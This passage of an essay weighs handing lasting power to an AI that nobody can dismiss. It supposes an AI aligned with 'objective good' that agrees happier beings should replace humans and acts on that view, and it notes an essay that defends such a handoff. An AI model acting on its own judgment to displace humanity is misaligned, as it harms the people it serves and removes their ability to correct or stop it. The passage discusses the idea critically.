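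A court can dismiss a trustee who steals, but nobody could dismiss the AI in Alexander's last arrangement, so the outcome depends on what its makers aligned it with. An AI aligned with what living people want would presumably keep humans around. One aligned with whatever is objectively good might come to agree with Shiller that happier beings should gradually take our place, and would then act on that view. Forethought, whose essay defends a handoff of this second kind, replies that on many philosophical views the objectively good is what we ourselves would want after ideal reflection. If that's true, we might have chosen even a result that looks alien to us now. But people who handed over power to protect their grandchildren would find out only afterwards whether ideal reflection favored keeping humans around.
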